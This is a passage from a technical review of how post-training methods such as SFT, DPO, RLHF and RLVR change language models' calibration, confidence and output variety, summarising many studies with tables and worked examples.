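None of this carries over to training that maximises a reward. Suppose a model gives its favoured answer with probability $q$ and a single rival the rest of the time, and the favoured answer is right on 60% of such questions. The pretraining loss is lowest at $q = 0.6$. If each right answer earns a reward of 1, the average reward is

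$$0.6q + 0.4(1 - q) = 0.4 + 0.2q$$

which is highest at $q = 1$. RLVR uses a reward of this kind directly, and the objective that RLHF and DPO share gives no reason to stop at 0.6 either. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore don't predict calibration after RLHF, DPO or RLVR, though they don't rule it out. SFT minimises the same kind of loss as pretraining, so their argument does extend to SFT, at least for questions like those in its examples.

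### Testing the prediction on open models

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on base and instruct models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, ranging from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. The evaluations used four sets of questions: TriviaQA (trivia), SimpleQA (facts chosen to be hard for language models), GSM8K (school arithmetic problems) and OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition mathematics). The researchers prompted the models for a single word or phrase, a full sentence, or step-by-step reasoning, and measured sampled confidence from 50 responses per question at a temperature of 1.

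Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, including those with fewer than a billion parameters. Their calibration differed little between one-word and full-sentence answers, as expected if calibration depends on the answer and not on its phrasing. Many of the instruct models were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident.

One comparison measured calibration at each training stage, using Mistral-7B and the publicly released Zephyr models trained from it with SFT and then DPO. The base and SFT models were both fairly well calibrated, while the DPO model was far more miscalibrated than either. This matches the theory's prediction, but it is a single family of models with one DPO recipe.

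The confidence measure has a known upward bias, because the most common answer in a batch of samples has probably come up more often than its true probability would suggest. *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) analyses this bias mathematically. If a model gives each of two answers half the time, the more common one will make up about 56% of 50 samples on average. The bias is greatest when a model's answers are spread out, so it inflates the confidence of base models more than that of tuned ones and can't explain the tuned models' overconfidence.

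Even without preference training, base models became underconfident when they reasoned step by step on the mathematics questions. On GSM8K, the most common final answer was almost always right, but it often had only a modest lead over the others. If 30 of 50 chains of reasoning reach the same answer, sampled confidence is 60%, even if such answers are right nearly every time. Instruct models that reasoned step by step were also underconfident on GSM8K, but overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2.

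The theory explains the base models' result, because a model that has to work through a problem can't predict its answer in advance. To test this, Nakkiran and colleagues gave five Qwen2.5 base models small add-ons, trained to predict each model's own answers to GSM8K from the question alone. Where the add-on predicted the answers well, the model tended to be well calibrated. The failures were the step-by-step runs and the smallest model when it answered in sentences.

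### How large is the gap?

In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared five base models with their instruct versions on 22,267 factual questions from TriviaQA and PopQA. They measured each model's confidence as the geometric mean of the token probabilities in its most likely response. A "confident error" in the table is a wrong answer with a confidence of at least 0.95.

| Model | Accuracy, base → tuned | Calibration error, base → tuned | Confident errors, base → tuned |
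|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 52.3% → 41.6% | 0.097 → 0.378 | 97 → 1,366 |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.9% → 37.9% | 0.042 → 0.400 | 50 → 1,768 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 55.3% → 45.6% | 0.018 → 0.262 | 38 → 596 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 57.7% → 47.6% | 0.017 → 0.264 | 56 → 560 |
| Qwen3-14B | 51.0% → 43.4% | 0.066 → 0.371 | 104 → 2,061 |

The confident errors were most common on fairly obscure subjects, where a warning would have been most useful.

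Unlike GPT-4 on its exams, these models also became less accurate, which accounts for part of the increase in calibration error. The base version of LLaMA-3.1-8B was 55% accurate, and its average confidence was within two points of that. If the tuned version was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence was about 72%, a rise of roughly 15 to 18 points, while its accuracy fell by about 10.

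The confidence measure is a bigger concern, because it depends on style. If a model answers just "Canberra", with probability 0.5, its confidence is 0.5. If it writes a 14-token sentence in which one token has probability 0.5 and the others are certain, its confidence is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, $0.5^{1/14}$, or about 0.95. A tuned model that had only learned to answer in full sentences could therefore produce many more "confident" errors with no change in its answer distribution.

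Huang and colleagues partly controlled for this by giving three tuned models the same bare prompts as the base models, without the usual chat formatting. Confident errors fell from 1,630 to 864 in Mistral-7B (the base model made 63), from 924 to 378 in Qwen3-8B (base 92) and from 637 to 108 in LLaMA-3-8B (base 18). Huang and colleagues conclude that changes to the models' weights explain most of the overconfidence. But by their counts, removing the chat format eliminated about half of the increase over the base model in Mistral-7B, two-thirds in Qwen3-8B and 85% in LLaMA-3-8B. The tuned models still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as their base models, so the format doesn't explain all of the increase.

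### Is SFT or preference training responsible?

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, followed LLaMA-7B through SFT and then RLHF. SFT (which they call instruction tuning) made calibration worse, and RLHF did no significant further harm. This result seems to contradict the Mistral comparison.

Zhu and colleagues tested the models on predicting ordinary text, on recalling the first token of a name in a Wikipedia passage, and on MMLU. Supervised fine-tuning on Alpaca, a set of instructions and responses that a GPT model had generated from 175 seed tasks, damaged calibration more than fine-tuning on the same number of conversations written by volunteers. They attribute this to the greater variety of the human conversations. Calibration also tended to get worse with each pass through the data. On MMLU, the model trained on human conversations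 was better calibrated than the original LLaMA after one pass, but its calibration worsened in later passes.

The damage was much smaller when they used LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. They also used LoRA for RLHF, which may be why RLHF caused no further harm. GPT-4, not people, provided the preference data by ranking responses from three language models.

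Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues (2023), in *SuperHF*, also started from LLaMA-7B, but found that SFT improved calibration on MMLU. They then compared ordinary RLHF with their own method, SuperHF, which samples a batch of responses, typically 16, and trains the model to imitate the one that a reward model scores highest, with a KL penalty. Like OpenAI, they put the probabilities of all four answer options into bins. The figures below are the mean squared distance between each model's calibration curve and perfect calibration, so lower is better.

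| Starting point | Before | After RLHF | After SuperHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 0.0212 | 0.0162 | 0.0158 |
| LLaMA-7B after SFT | 0.0081 | 0.0102 | 0.0050 |

Starting from the SFT model, RLHF made calibration slightly worse and SuperHF made it better. The differences are modest. Taking square roots gives a typical gap of about 9 percentage points before preference training, 10 after RLHF and 7 after SuperHF. In the top row, where training started from the original LLaMA, RLHF improved calibration, but this is hard to interpret because RLHF did not significantly raise the reward.

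Mukobi and colleagues suggest that SuperHF does better because it trains with the same type of loss as pretraining, but that can't be the full explanation. The loss favours calibration to whatever text the model imitates, and here that text is the model's own highest-scoring responses, which may be wrong. Without the KL penalty, SuperHF also collapsed into very similar responses. Still, the results show that two methods can use the same type of reward and have opposite effects on calibration.

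*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) tests the training objective more directly by applying SFT, reinforcement learning and DPO to Qwen3-4B using the same underlying data. SFT produced well-calibrated confidence, while reinforcement learning and DPO made calibration worse. In the DPO pairs, the preferred response was the answer used for SFT, and the rejected response was a random wrong label on the classification tasks and an empty string on TriviaQA and GSM8K. Human taste therefore played no part in the result. But these pairs are very unlike ordinary preference data, and the starting model was already an instruct model.

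| Study | Starting model | After SFT | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nakkiran and colleagues | Mistral-7B | Fairly well calibrated | Much worse (DPO) |
| Zhu and colleagues | LLaMA-7B | Usually worse | Little further change (RLHF) |
| Mukobi and colleagues | LLaMA-7B | Better | Slightly worse (RLHF) or better (SuperHF) |
| *Know When You're Wrong* | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Well calibrated | Worse (DPO) |

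The studies may disagree about SFT because they used different data and trained for different lengths of time. The choice of base model can't explain the disagreement, since two of the studies started from LLaMA-7B and reached opposite results. This would fit the theory that an SFT model should be calibrated on questions like its training examples as long as it has not overfitted them. *Know When You're Wrong* used training answers from the same tasks as its tests, so its test questions were like its training examples. Zhu and colleagues trained on general instructions, tested on something else, and made three passes through a small dataset.

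The studies also measure confidence in different ways. The probability of a name's first token is not the same as the probability of the whole answer, and it can change just because a model becomes more likely to start its reply with "The". The choice of measure affects findings about base models too. Zhu and colleagues found that larger base models were generally better calibrated, but Nakkiran and colleagues found no such trend when they grouped responses by meaning.

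These studies fairly consistently find that DPO damages calibration. The evidence on RLHF is weaker, because the open experiments were small and OpenAI's plots combine all of GPT-4's post-training. Some of the changes in a modern assistant also come from other stages of training. Huang and colleagues followed a LLaMA-3.1-8B model through SFT, DPO and RLVR, and found that SFT narrowed the choice of first token and DPO then widened the favoured token's lead. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), RLVR raised the average confidence of Qwen3-8B from about 0.88 to above 0.98 and made its calibration on competition mathematics worse.

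### Saying an answer and believing it

Soon after OpenAI published its plots, readers objected to how people were interpreting them. The probability that a model outputs "yes" need not be the probability it assigns to "yes" being true. For a base model the two should be close, because its task is to predict what comes next. A tuned model's task is to give a good reply. A helpful person who is 80% sure that the answer is A will say "A", or better, "probably A", every time, rather than saying "B" one time in five.

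On this view, it is sensible for a model to collapse onto the favoured answer. If a calibrated base model puts 80% on one answer and 20% on another, a single reply sampled from it will be right 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time. A model that always gives the favoured answer will be right 80% of the time. Someone who reads only one reply is better off with the second model, even though it is badly calibrated, because it gives that answer 100% of the time and is right only 80% of the time.

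The objection does not fit GPT-4 perfectly. If the tuned model had put all its probability on its best answer, no option would have had an intermediate probability, but OpenAI's plot includes such options, and they are also miscalibrated. One can also reply that on a plain yes-or-no question of fact, truth should be the only thing that makes one answer better than the other. If training scored the model's probabilities with something like the Brier score, the best probability of saying "yes" would be the probability that "yes" is true. These two probabilities differ because preference training scores the reply and not the probabilities behind it.

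If tuned models just give their best answer every time, agreement among their samples should stop separating right answers from wrong ones. Huang and colleagues found this when they measured the separation with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer looks more certain than a randomly chosen wrong one (0.5 is no better than guessing). Agreement among samples had an AUROC of 0.78 in base models and 0.51 in instruct models. For 68.4% of the instruct models' confident errors, repeated sampling produced the same false answer.

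We would also see this result if the models had lost their uncertainty altogether, so it can't settle the matter. It also doesn't prove that the probabilities have become useless. For the confident errors, Huang and colleagues drew 10 samples per question at a temperature of 0.7, which favours repetition. Ten samples will usually look identical whether the model gives an answer 99% or 99.99% of the time, but the difference could still be informative.

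If the uncertainty has moved elsewhere, it may appear in the probabilities a model states when asked. The post *are language models good at making predictions* describes a test in which GPT-4 gave probabilities for future events. Events it rated at 80% happened about 60% to 75% of the time, and events it rated at 20% happened about 35% to 40% of the time. Its probabilities were too extreme, but they still distinguished likely events from unlikely ones. Without a base model for comparison, we can't tell whether tuning made them better or worse.

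Wang and colleagues compared stated confidence with answer frequency in five commercial models, from the ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Mistral families. They chose each model's answer from one batch of samples and measured its frequency in another, which avoids the upward bias described earlier. On most combinations of model and benchmark, this frequency was better calibrated than the confidence the model stated. This makes it unlikely that tuning has simply moved a well-calibrated estimate from the samples into words. A later section examines whether such an estimate exists inside the model and whether rescaling the model's probabilities can recover one.

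The objection is correct that a high calibration error doesn't prove a tuned model has lost information the base model had. But that is little help to someone whose software compares several replies to decide when to call in a human. This works only if the replies differ when the model is likely to be wrong.

### Frontier models in 2026

Recent figures for commercial models mostly concern stated confidence, because their developers rarely release the models' probabilities.

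| Model | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | Answering questions from clean evidence | 98.5% average confidence, 82.9% right (answers with stated confidence of 90% or more) |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra | Resolving open conjectures | 61.7% average confidence, 10.3% resolved |
| GPT-5.2 | Filling gaps in proofs | Calibration error 0.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 | Filling gaps in proofs | Calibration error 0.12 |
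| Claude Opus 4.5 | Filling gaps in proofs | Calibration error 0.13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | ConfidenceBench | Brier score 0.103 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | ConfidenceBench | Brier score 0.367 |

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested question answering and found that GPT-5.6-sol put almost all its answers in the top confidence range, so its stated confidence did little to help users decide which answers to check. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the same task and became mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried. Both models are tuned assistants, so tuning does not always cause severe overconfidence.

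The conjectures come from *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, in which Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked the model how likely it was to resolve each of 87 open problems in geometric analysis and then had it try. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the score of about 0.093 it would have received by giving every problem a 10.3% chance. The model was forecasting its own success at research, which is much harder to judge than whether it remembers a fact.

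An average can hide large calibration errors, as the proof task in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) shows. GPT-5.2 was off by only 0.008 at its highest confidence level but by 0.5 at another. Gemini 3.1 was off by 0.75 at its worst level.

In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), larger models beat smaller ones of the same generation, but newer models did not always beat older ones. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, for example, did worse than Google's 2.5 models. Accuracy may explain part of these differences, because a Brier score depends on how often a model is right as well as on how well its confidence matches its accuracy. On questions designed to be unknowable, strong models tended to be underconfident, stating the 25% confidence that the test assigned to "I don't know" even though their guesses were right considerably more often.

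None of these studies includes the base model behind a commercial assistant, so they show how well today's assistants are calibrated but not how much of their calibration error comes from preference training.

### The answers below the favourite

Nearly all the studies above, like most calibration studies, check calibration only on the answer the model favours. The theory of Nakkiran and colleagues doesn't predict calibration on the other answers, even for base models. To correct every answer's probability, a model would need a separate adjustment for each possible pattern of probabilities over all the answers, and there are too many patterns to learn.

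OpenAI and Mukobi and colleagues plotted every multiple-choice option, not only the model's top answer. For GPT-4, the base model's low error therefore extended beyond its top answers, as did the damage after tuning. But pooling all the options can hide errors that cancel out. Suppose a model gives its second choice a probability of 20% on every question, and that choice is right 10% of the time in history and 30% of the time in chemistry. With equal numbers of questions from each subject, the pooled plot would show perfect calibration at 20%, even though that probability is too high in history and too low in chemistry.

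## Are the lost alternatives errors, wordings or real rivals?

To find out which responses training removes, researchers have sampled models many times before and after tuning and compared the results.

### Early reports

Conjecture's *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022) described a tuned version of GPT-3, text-davinci-002, that put nearly all its probability on a few outputs. When asked for a random integer, for example, it kept giving 97. The post originally attributed the collapse to RLHF in its title. A correction, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, explained that OpenAI had used a different method with the same human feedback data. According to a follow-up post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, that method was fine-tuning on highly rated samples. The best-known early example of collapse attributed to RLHF therefore came from supervised fine-tuning (SFT)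 on data shaped by human ratings.

The follow-up also tested text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF. This model did not collapse onto 97, and across four prompts the tuned models' next tokens were not consistently more predictable than the base model's. One commenter objected that this measure could miss what users were noticing. Even if every story a model writes ends in a wedding party, each word along the way may still be hard to predict, so detecting that kind of collapse requires comparing whole responses.

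Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) studied RLHF's effect on variety in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. According to the summary by Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, RLHF made summaries less varied, both for a single prompt and across prompts, but made no meaningful difference to variety on instruction-following tasks.

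### The case that little of value is lost

In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) asked whether less varied responses also contain less useful information. They compared the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model with its tuned version, Llama 2 Chat, using one set of questions on disputed topics, such as whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's ark, and another of broad questions and requests for advice.

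On the disputed topics, the average word overlap between two responses to the same question was 0.17 for the base model and 0.36 for the chat model, where 1 means identical vocabulary. The chat model's responses were also about 11 times as long, and GPT-4 rated them more helpful (4.78 out of 5, against 2.21).

To find out what was missing from chat responses, Lake and colleagues drew five base responses for each one. GPT-4 rated how helpful each base response was and how fully the chat response covered its information. The chat response usually covered the helpful base responses, and those with content missing from it tended to be unhelpful. Lake and colleagues conclude that tuning filters out poor material and combines several base responses into one longer answer.

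The models' positions on disputed questions fit this account. GPT-4 labelled each response "yes", "no", "both" or "other". The base model mostly answered yes or no, whereas the chat model gave many more "both" responses, a shift towards what researchers call Overton pluralism. The chat model's five responses to a question also agreed with each other more often.

Lake and colleagues then tried to get the base model to imitate the chat model using only a prompt. The best prompts included example answers from the chat model and a summary of the answer to imitate. On the advice questions, the closest of five base responses had a word overlap of 0.33 with the chat response, nearly as high as the average of 0.34 between two chat responses. Taking the best of five attempts favors the base model, but the result still supports the idea that the base model can already produce answers like the tuned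 model's. The experiment did not test whether the tuned model can still produce the base model's alternatives.

A tuned answer may mention every alternative but no longer convey how likely each one is. Suppose a base model answers "yes" 70% of the time and "no" 30%, and these shares are calibrated. If the tuned model always presents both sides, a reader can no longer tell that "yes" is more than twice as likely. A careful response could state the odds in words, but the label "both" does not record whether it did.

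The measures could also miss rare alternatives. Lake and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which squares each token's probability and then rescales. A one-token answer with a probability of 5%, competing against a single 95% answer, drops to about 0.3%. It would appear in about 1.4% of batches of five samples. The study is therefore most informative about content that the base model produces fairly often.

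Helpfulness ratings can also miss a real rival to "Yes", because a bare "No" may get a low rating for explaining nothing. Lake and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4's judgements are imperfect and that they tested no model larger than 7 billion parameters. They also warn against assuming that tuned models will handle diverse viewpoints well in high-stakes settings.

### Where Olmo 3 loses its variety

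Karouzos and colleagues measured variety at each stage of training, using 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on 15 tasks. The tasks included summaries, code, mathematics, stories and questions about values. The versions belong to three families with the same base model:

- Think models reason step by step before answering. Their SFT used about 2.3 million examples from two other reasoning models.
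- Instruct models answer directly. Their SFT started from the Think model after its own SFT and used examples from a wider range of sources.
- RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to RLVR, without SFT or DPO.

The next table gives the average change in variety of meaning, as a percentage of the base model's variety. As in the earlier story results, this variety is the average distance between the responses' embeddings (their numerical representations).

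| Family | SFT | DPO | RLVR | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | None | None | −7 | 93% |

In both families that went through all three stages, SFT removed more variety than DPO, the only stage of preference training. DPO accounts for 23 points of Instruct's 66-point loss and only 4 points of Think's. But Think had little variety left by the time it reached DPO, so its figure doesn't show what DPO would do to a base model. Instruct's SFT figure is also a net result, because SFT started from a model that had already lost 62% of its variety, and training on broader data restored part of that.

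The averages hide large differences between tasks. In the Instruct family, DPO removed a further 63% of the base model's variety on predicting code output and 53% on summarising news articles, but only 2% on WildBench, a set of real user requests. On GSM8K's arithmetic problems, it increased variety by 21%. Some of the preference data came from GPT models rather than people, so these results don't directly measure the effect of human taste.

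RL-Zero's 93% may not show that RLVR is nearly harmless to variety, because these models also improved much less. They answered 50% to 61% of GSM8K problems correctly on a single attempt, close to the base model's 56% and far below Think's 93%. They may have kept their variety partly because training had changed them so little.

Karouzos and colleagues also made the Think models answer without reasoning first, and reported that this did not restore variety. Their figures support this on most tasks but not on summaries. For summaries of Reddit posts, variety of meaning doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. But the summaries' quality fell sharply, so the extra variety may not have been useful.

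### Meaning, vocabulary and answers

Across the 15 tasks, average variety of meaning fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 in the final Think model and 0.11 in the final Instruct model. By a related measure, 16 responses from the base model contained the equivalent of about 3.4 distinct ones, compared with about 1.8 after tuning. In both families, variety of vocabulary rose on 10 of the 15 tasks and fell on the other five (one summarisation, two mathematics and two coding tasks).

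So on many tasks, tuning made the models' wording more varied but their content more similar. Some of the increase in vocabulary may come from reducing repetition, since base models can get stuck repeating the same few sentences, an observation also made in the follow-up post on mode collapse.

However, similarity between embeddings does not measure calibration. Suppose a model answers "Canberra" with probability $p$ and "Sydney" otherwise, and $d$ is the distance between the embeddings of the two answers. Ignoring differences in wording, the average distance between two responses is

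$$2p(1-p)\,d$$

The score is $0.42d$ at both $p = 0.7$ and $p = 0.3$, so a model that favours the wrong city gets the same score as one that favours the right city. A model that always gives the right answer scores zero, even though its confidence is justified. The score also depends on $d$, which reflects how the embedding software represents the two sentences, not how much the difference matters to a reader.

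Opposing answers can have similar embeddings because they discuss the same subject. Karouzos and colleagues checked for this with a classifier that judged whether pairs of responses implied or contradicted each other. A score above 1 means that contradictions outweigh agreement. On PRISM, a set of conversations about values and contested topics, Think's embedding variety fell by 78%, but its contradiction score fell only from 1.09 to 1.04, so contradictions still outweighed agreement. Instruct's score fell to 0.95. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether Think's remaining contradictions reflected a real range of views or inconsistency.

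Multiple-choice questions allow a more direct comparison, because researchers can measure a model's uncertainty over the answers separately from the wording of its explanations. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) made both measurements for paired base and instruct models on MMLU and on ARC-Easy, a set of science questions. When tuning reduced uncertainty over the answers, the vocabulary of the explanations sometimes became more varied and sometimes less, depending on the model and the measure. Variety of vocabulary is therefore an unreliable guide to a model's uncertainty over the answers.

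### How much of the loss is removed error?

A model that stops making mistakes will give less varied responses, but that loss of variety is harmless. To separate it from other losses, Karouzos and colleagues measured variety among all responses and then among correct responses only, on six tasks with automatic checks. The last column below gives the loss among correct responses divided by the loss among all responses, calculated from their averages for the base and final Instruct models.

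| Task | Base, all | Base, correct | Instruct, all | Instruct, correct | Loss that remains among correct responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 0.172 | 0.135 | 0.078 | 0.074 | 65% |
| MATH-Algebra | 0.146 | 0.119 | 0.057 | 0.057 | 70% |
| MATH-Geometry | 0.198 | 0.145 | 0.101 | 0.087 | 60% |
| IFEval (following format rules) | 0.349 | 0.333 | 0.154 | 0.155 | 91% |
| HumanEval (code) | 0.411 | 0.123 | 0.093 | 0.091 | 10% |
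| MBPP (code) | 0.291 | 0.196 | 0.069 | 0.058 | 62% |

Almost all of the lost variety on HumanEval came from wrong programs, while most of it on IFEval, where many different texts can satisfy the same rules, came from acceptable responses. Karouzos and colleagues also conclude that the split depends on the task. They report that 38% of the loss on MBPP remains after removing errors, but their averages suggest that 38% is the share explained by removing errors.

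The comparison isn't exact, because variety among correct responses can only be measured on prompts where the model gave at least two. For a weak base model, those are mostly the easier prompts. If easier prompts also allow fewer kinds of solution, the table understates the base model's variety among correct responses to the full set.

Preference training can remove errors and good responses at the same time. As Karouzos and colleagues note, *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) found that preference-tuned models had more variety among high-quality outputs. A model that produces many more good responses can offer more good alternatives in total, even if any two of them are more alike than before.

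In the mathematics tasks, all correct responses to a problem share the same final answer, so the narrowing among them is a loss of methods or explanations. This may make a model less useful to a student who wants to see a second method, but it does not affect the distribution of final answers. Any rival final answers are among the responses that this comparison excludes as errors.

Many of those errors were scattered. The base model got 56% of GSM8K problems right on a single attempt, but voting, which takes the most common of 16 answers, raised this to 80%. Voting could not have helped so much if the wrong answers had usually been the same. For Think, voting added only 0.4 percentage points, because its samples rarely differed. On TruthfulQA, voting made both the base model and Think less accurate, because the most frequent answer was often a common misconception and the right answer was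 one of its rivals.

### Do rare right answers survive?

If the right answer is unlikely, it may appear only after many samples. Researchers measure this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ samples is right. When a single sample is right with probability $q$,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-q)^k$$

Suppose a base model has a 50% chance of solving one problem and a 5% chance of solving another. After training, the chances are 95% and zero. Average accuracy on a single attempt rises from 27.5% to 47.5%. But with 16 attempts at each problem, the base model would solve about 78% of them on average and the trained model only about 50%, because the trained model never produces the right answer to the second problem.

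Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) observed this kind of reversal in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* According to Karouzos and colleagues' summary, base models did better than RLVR-trained ones when allowed many samples. RLVR trains models on automatic checks, so the result may not carry over to preference training.

The RL-Zero models do not show the same loss at 16 samples. They scored 77% to 81% on MATH-Algebra, where the base model scored 76%, and 52% to 58% on MATH-Geometry, where it scored 50%. The two results are compatible, because 16 samples may be too few for the base model's rare successes to matter.

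The Instruct family allows a check on preference training itself, because Karouzos and colleagues measured pass@16 before and after DPO. All figures are percentages.

| Task | Base | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 94.8 | 95.4 | 96.2 | 95.2 |
| MATH-Algebra | 75.6 | 83.2 | 81.6 | 81.2 |
| MATH-Geometry | 50.3 | 61.0 | 54.9 | 63.3 |
| MBPP | 54.0 | 54.8 | 53.6 | 53.2 |
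| IFEval | 74.1 | 90.6 | 89.6 | 89.3 |
| CRUXEval (predicting code output) | 61.0 | 73.6 | 84.5 | 76.2 |
| TruthfulQA | 28.5 | 24.0 | 20.8 | 19.6 |

DPO lowered pass@16 on five of the seven tasks, though three of the drops were under two points. The final model still matched or beat the base model on every task except TruthfulQA and, by a small margin, MBPP. So on most tasks, tuning as a whole did not make right answers harder to find in 16 samples.

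TruthfulQA is the best evidence here for the loss of real rivals. The base model gave a right answer at least once in 16 attempts on 28.5% of questions, and the final Instruct model did so on 19.6%. In the Think family, the share fell from 21.5% after SFT to 13.8% after DPO, then recovered to 19.3% after RLVR. In both families, preference training made right answers rarer on questions where the popular answer is often wrong. This evidence is limited because every model scored only about 7% to 12% on a single attempt, and the scoring may have rejected some right answers because of their wording.

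A model that solves more problems on a single attempt can solve fewer when each model gets many attempts. On HumanEval, Think solved 87.7% of problems on a single attempt and Instruct solved 81.2%. With 16 attempts, Instruct led 98.2% to 95.7% because Think's extra attempts more often repeated the same solution.

### Studies that find no collapse, or too much variety

*From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (Mahapatra, 2026) compared how often 24 features of style, including bullet points, semicolons and the phrase "delve into", appear in model and human text. It found no statistically significant difference between base and tuned models in four matched pairs. The base models' style was already far from human. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, used "delve into" about 178 times as often as people do.

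The lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that tuning has no effect. In three of the four pairs, the average overuse of these features more than doubled. The instruct version of OLMo-1B used them at about 105 times the human rate on average, compared with 8 times for its base model, but the p-value was 0.26. Its section headers alone appeared at nearly 2,100 times the human rate. If the average covers all 24 features equally, headers account for about 87 of the 105. With such uneven data, a test could easily miss a large change. These features also measure style, so they couldn't detect a change in the model's answers.

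Skobelev and colleagues found that tuned models can be too varied as well as too uniform. They measured the chance that two independent responses from the same source match, and divided the model's figure by the human one. A ratio above 1 means the model's responses are less varied than people's, and a ratio below 1 means they are more varied. If people gave answer A 70% of the time and B 30%, two of them would agree with probability $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.58$. A model that always gave A would have a ratio of $1/0.58 \approx 1.72$, and one that gave A and B equally often would have a ratio of $0.5/0.58 \approx 0.86$.

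Skobelev and colleagues tested four small instruction-tuned models, two from the Gemma family and two from the Qwen family. On opinion surveys, three of the four repeated themselves more than people did. For coding, the models wrote 32 programs for each of up to 2,647 problems, and the researchers compared the programs' structure instead of looking for exact matches. Both Gemma models were less varied than human programmers, while both Qwen models were more varied. The median ratios comparing the models with human programmers ran from 0.74 to 1.64.

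Some of the Qwen models' extra variety may come from mistakes. The human programs all passed the problem's tests, whereas the models' programs only had to be valid Python. A model that wrote many different wrong programs would look more varied than a group of people who all solved the problem. The study also didn't include the base models, so it can't show whether tuning increased or reduced the variety.

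After further SFT on human solutions, the median ratios moved towards 1 from both directions. Skobelev and colleagues prove that the gap between the two matching probabilities is at most the square root of the KL divergence of the model from the human distribution. A model that imitates people closely enough must therefore reproduce their degree of variety. But a model can also match that degree of variety without imitating people closely. If people favour A over B by 70/30 and a model favours B over A by 70/30, the ratio is still exactly 1.

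## Can a tuned model still randomise when it should?

Human variety is a loose standard for a model, because people are not ideally varied. Some games provide an exact standard. If a rock-paper-scissors player chooses rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, an opponent who learns this can play paper every round, winning 50% of rounds and losing 25%.

A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over moves. A pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. In rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose each move a third of the time, in an unpredictable order, so that every reply wins, loses and ties equally often. Always playing the same move is therefore a mistake, even for a well-informed model.

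### Base and tuned models against an informed opponent

West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, compared the base version of Llama 3.1 with four tuned versions, at both 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Three came from successive stages of Tulu 3, an open training recipe that applies SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. The fourth was Llama-Instruct, Meta's own assistant.

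They first asked the models for a random whole number from 0 to 10 and collected 1,500 valid answers from each. The tuned models tended to favour 7, which people also pick too often, and Llama-Instruct gave it most of the time. The chi-squared statistic, which measures how far the answers are from equal shares, was roughly ten times as high for the tuned models as for the base models, or higher. The base models' most common answer was also 7, so tuning seems to have amplified an existing bias, much as training can widen one answer's lead over another when both earn the same reward.

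West and Potts raised the sampling temperature of the 8B tuned models until their next-token entropy was at least as high as the base model's. The tuned models still generated less evenly distributed numbers than the base model, because much of the added randomness produced invalid answers.

Asking for ten numbers in one reply made the overall distribution of numbers more even, and the three 70B Tulu models then beat their base model on the chi-squared measure. But the tuned models avoided repeating numbers within a reply. Ten random draws from eleven numbers contain about three repeats on average, and only about one sequence in 650 has none. The most common number of repeats was zero for every tuned model and three for the base models.

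In the games, the models played against a program that could read their next-token probabilities. Before each round of rock-paper-scissors, the program added up the probabilities for each move and played the move that beats the most likely one. In hide-and-seek, it searched the place where the model was most likely to hide. A player who hides at random among seven places escapes six times in seven, for a net score (percentage of wins minus percentage of losses) of 71.4.

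| Model | Rock-paper-scissors, 8B | Rock-paper-scissors, 70B | Hide-and-seek, 8B | Hide-and-seek, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform random play | 0 | 0 | 71.4 | 71.4 |
| Base | −21.6 | −15.0 | 33.8 | 51.0 |
| Tulu, after SFT | −25.4 | −21.3 | −18.2 | 6.2 |
| Tulu, after DPO | −34.9 | −34.0 | −50.0 | −30.2 |
| Tulu, full recipe | −40.1 | −33.6 | −55.2 | −33.6 |
| Llama-Instruct | −36.9 | −50.1 | −13.0 | −38.0 |

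The base models did best in every column but were still far from equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors they typically gave their most likely move a probability of about a half, rather than the equilibrium third. The tuned models were more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss, and the 70B Llama-Instruct sometimes put nearly all its probability on one move.

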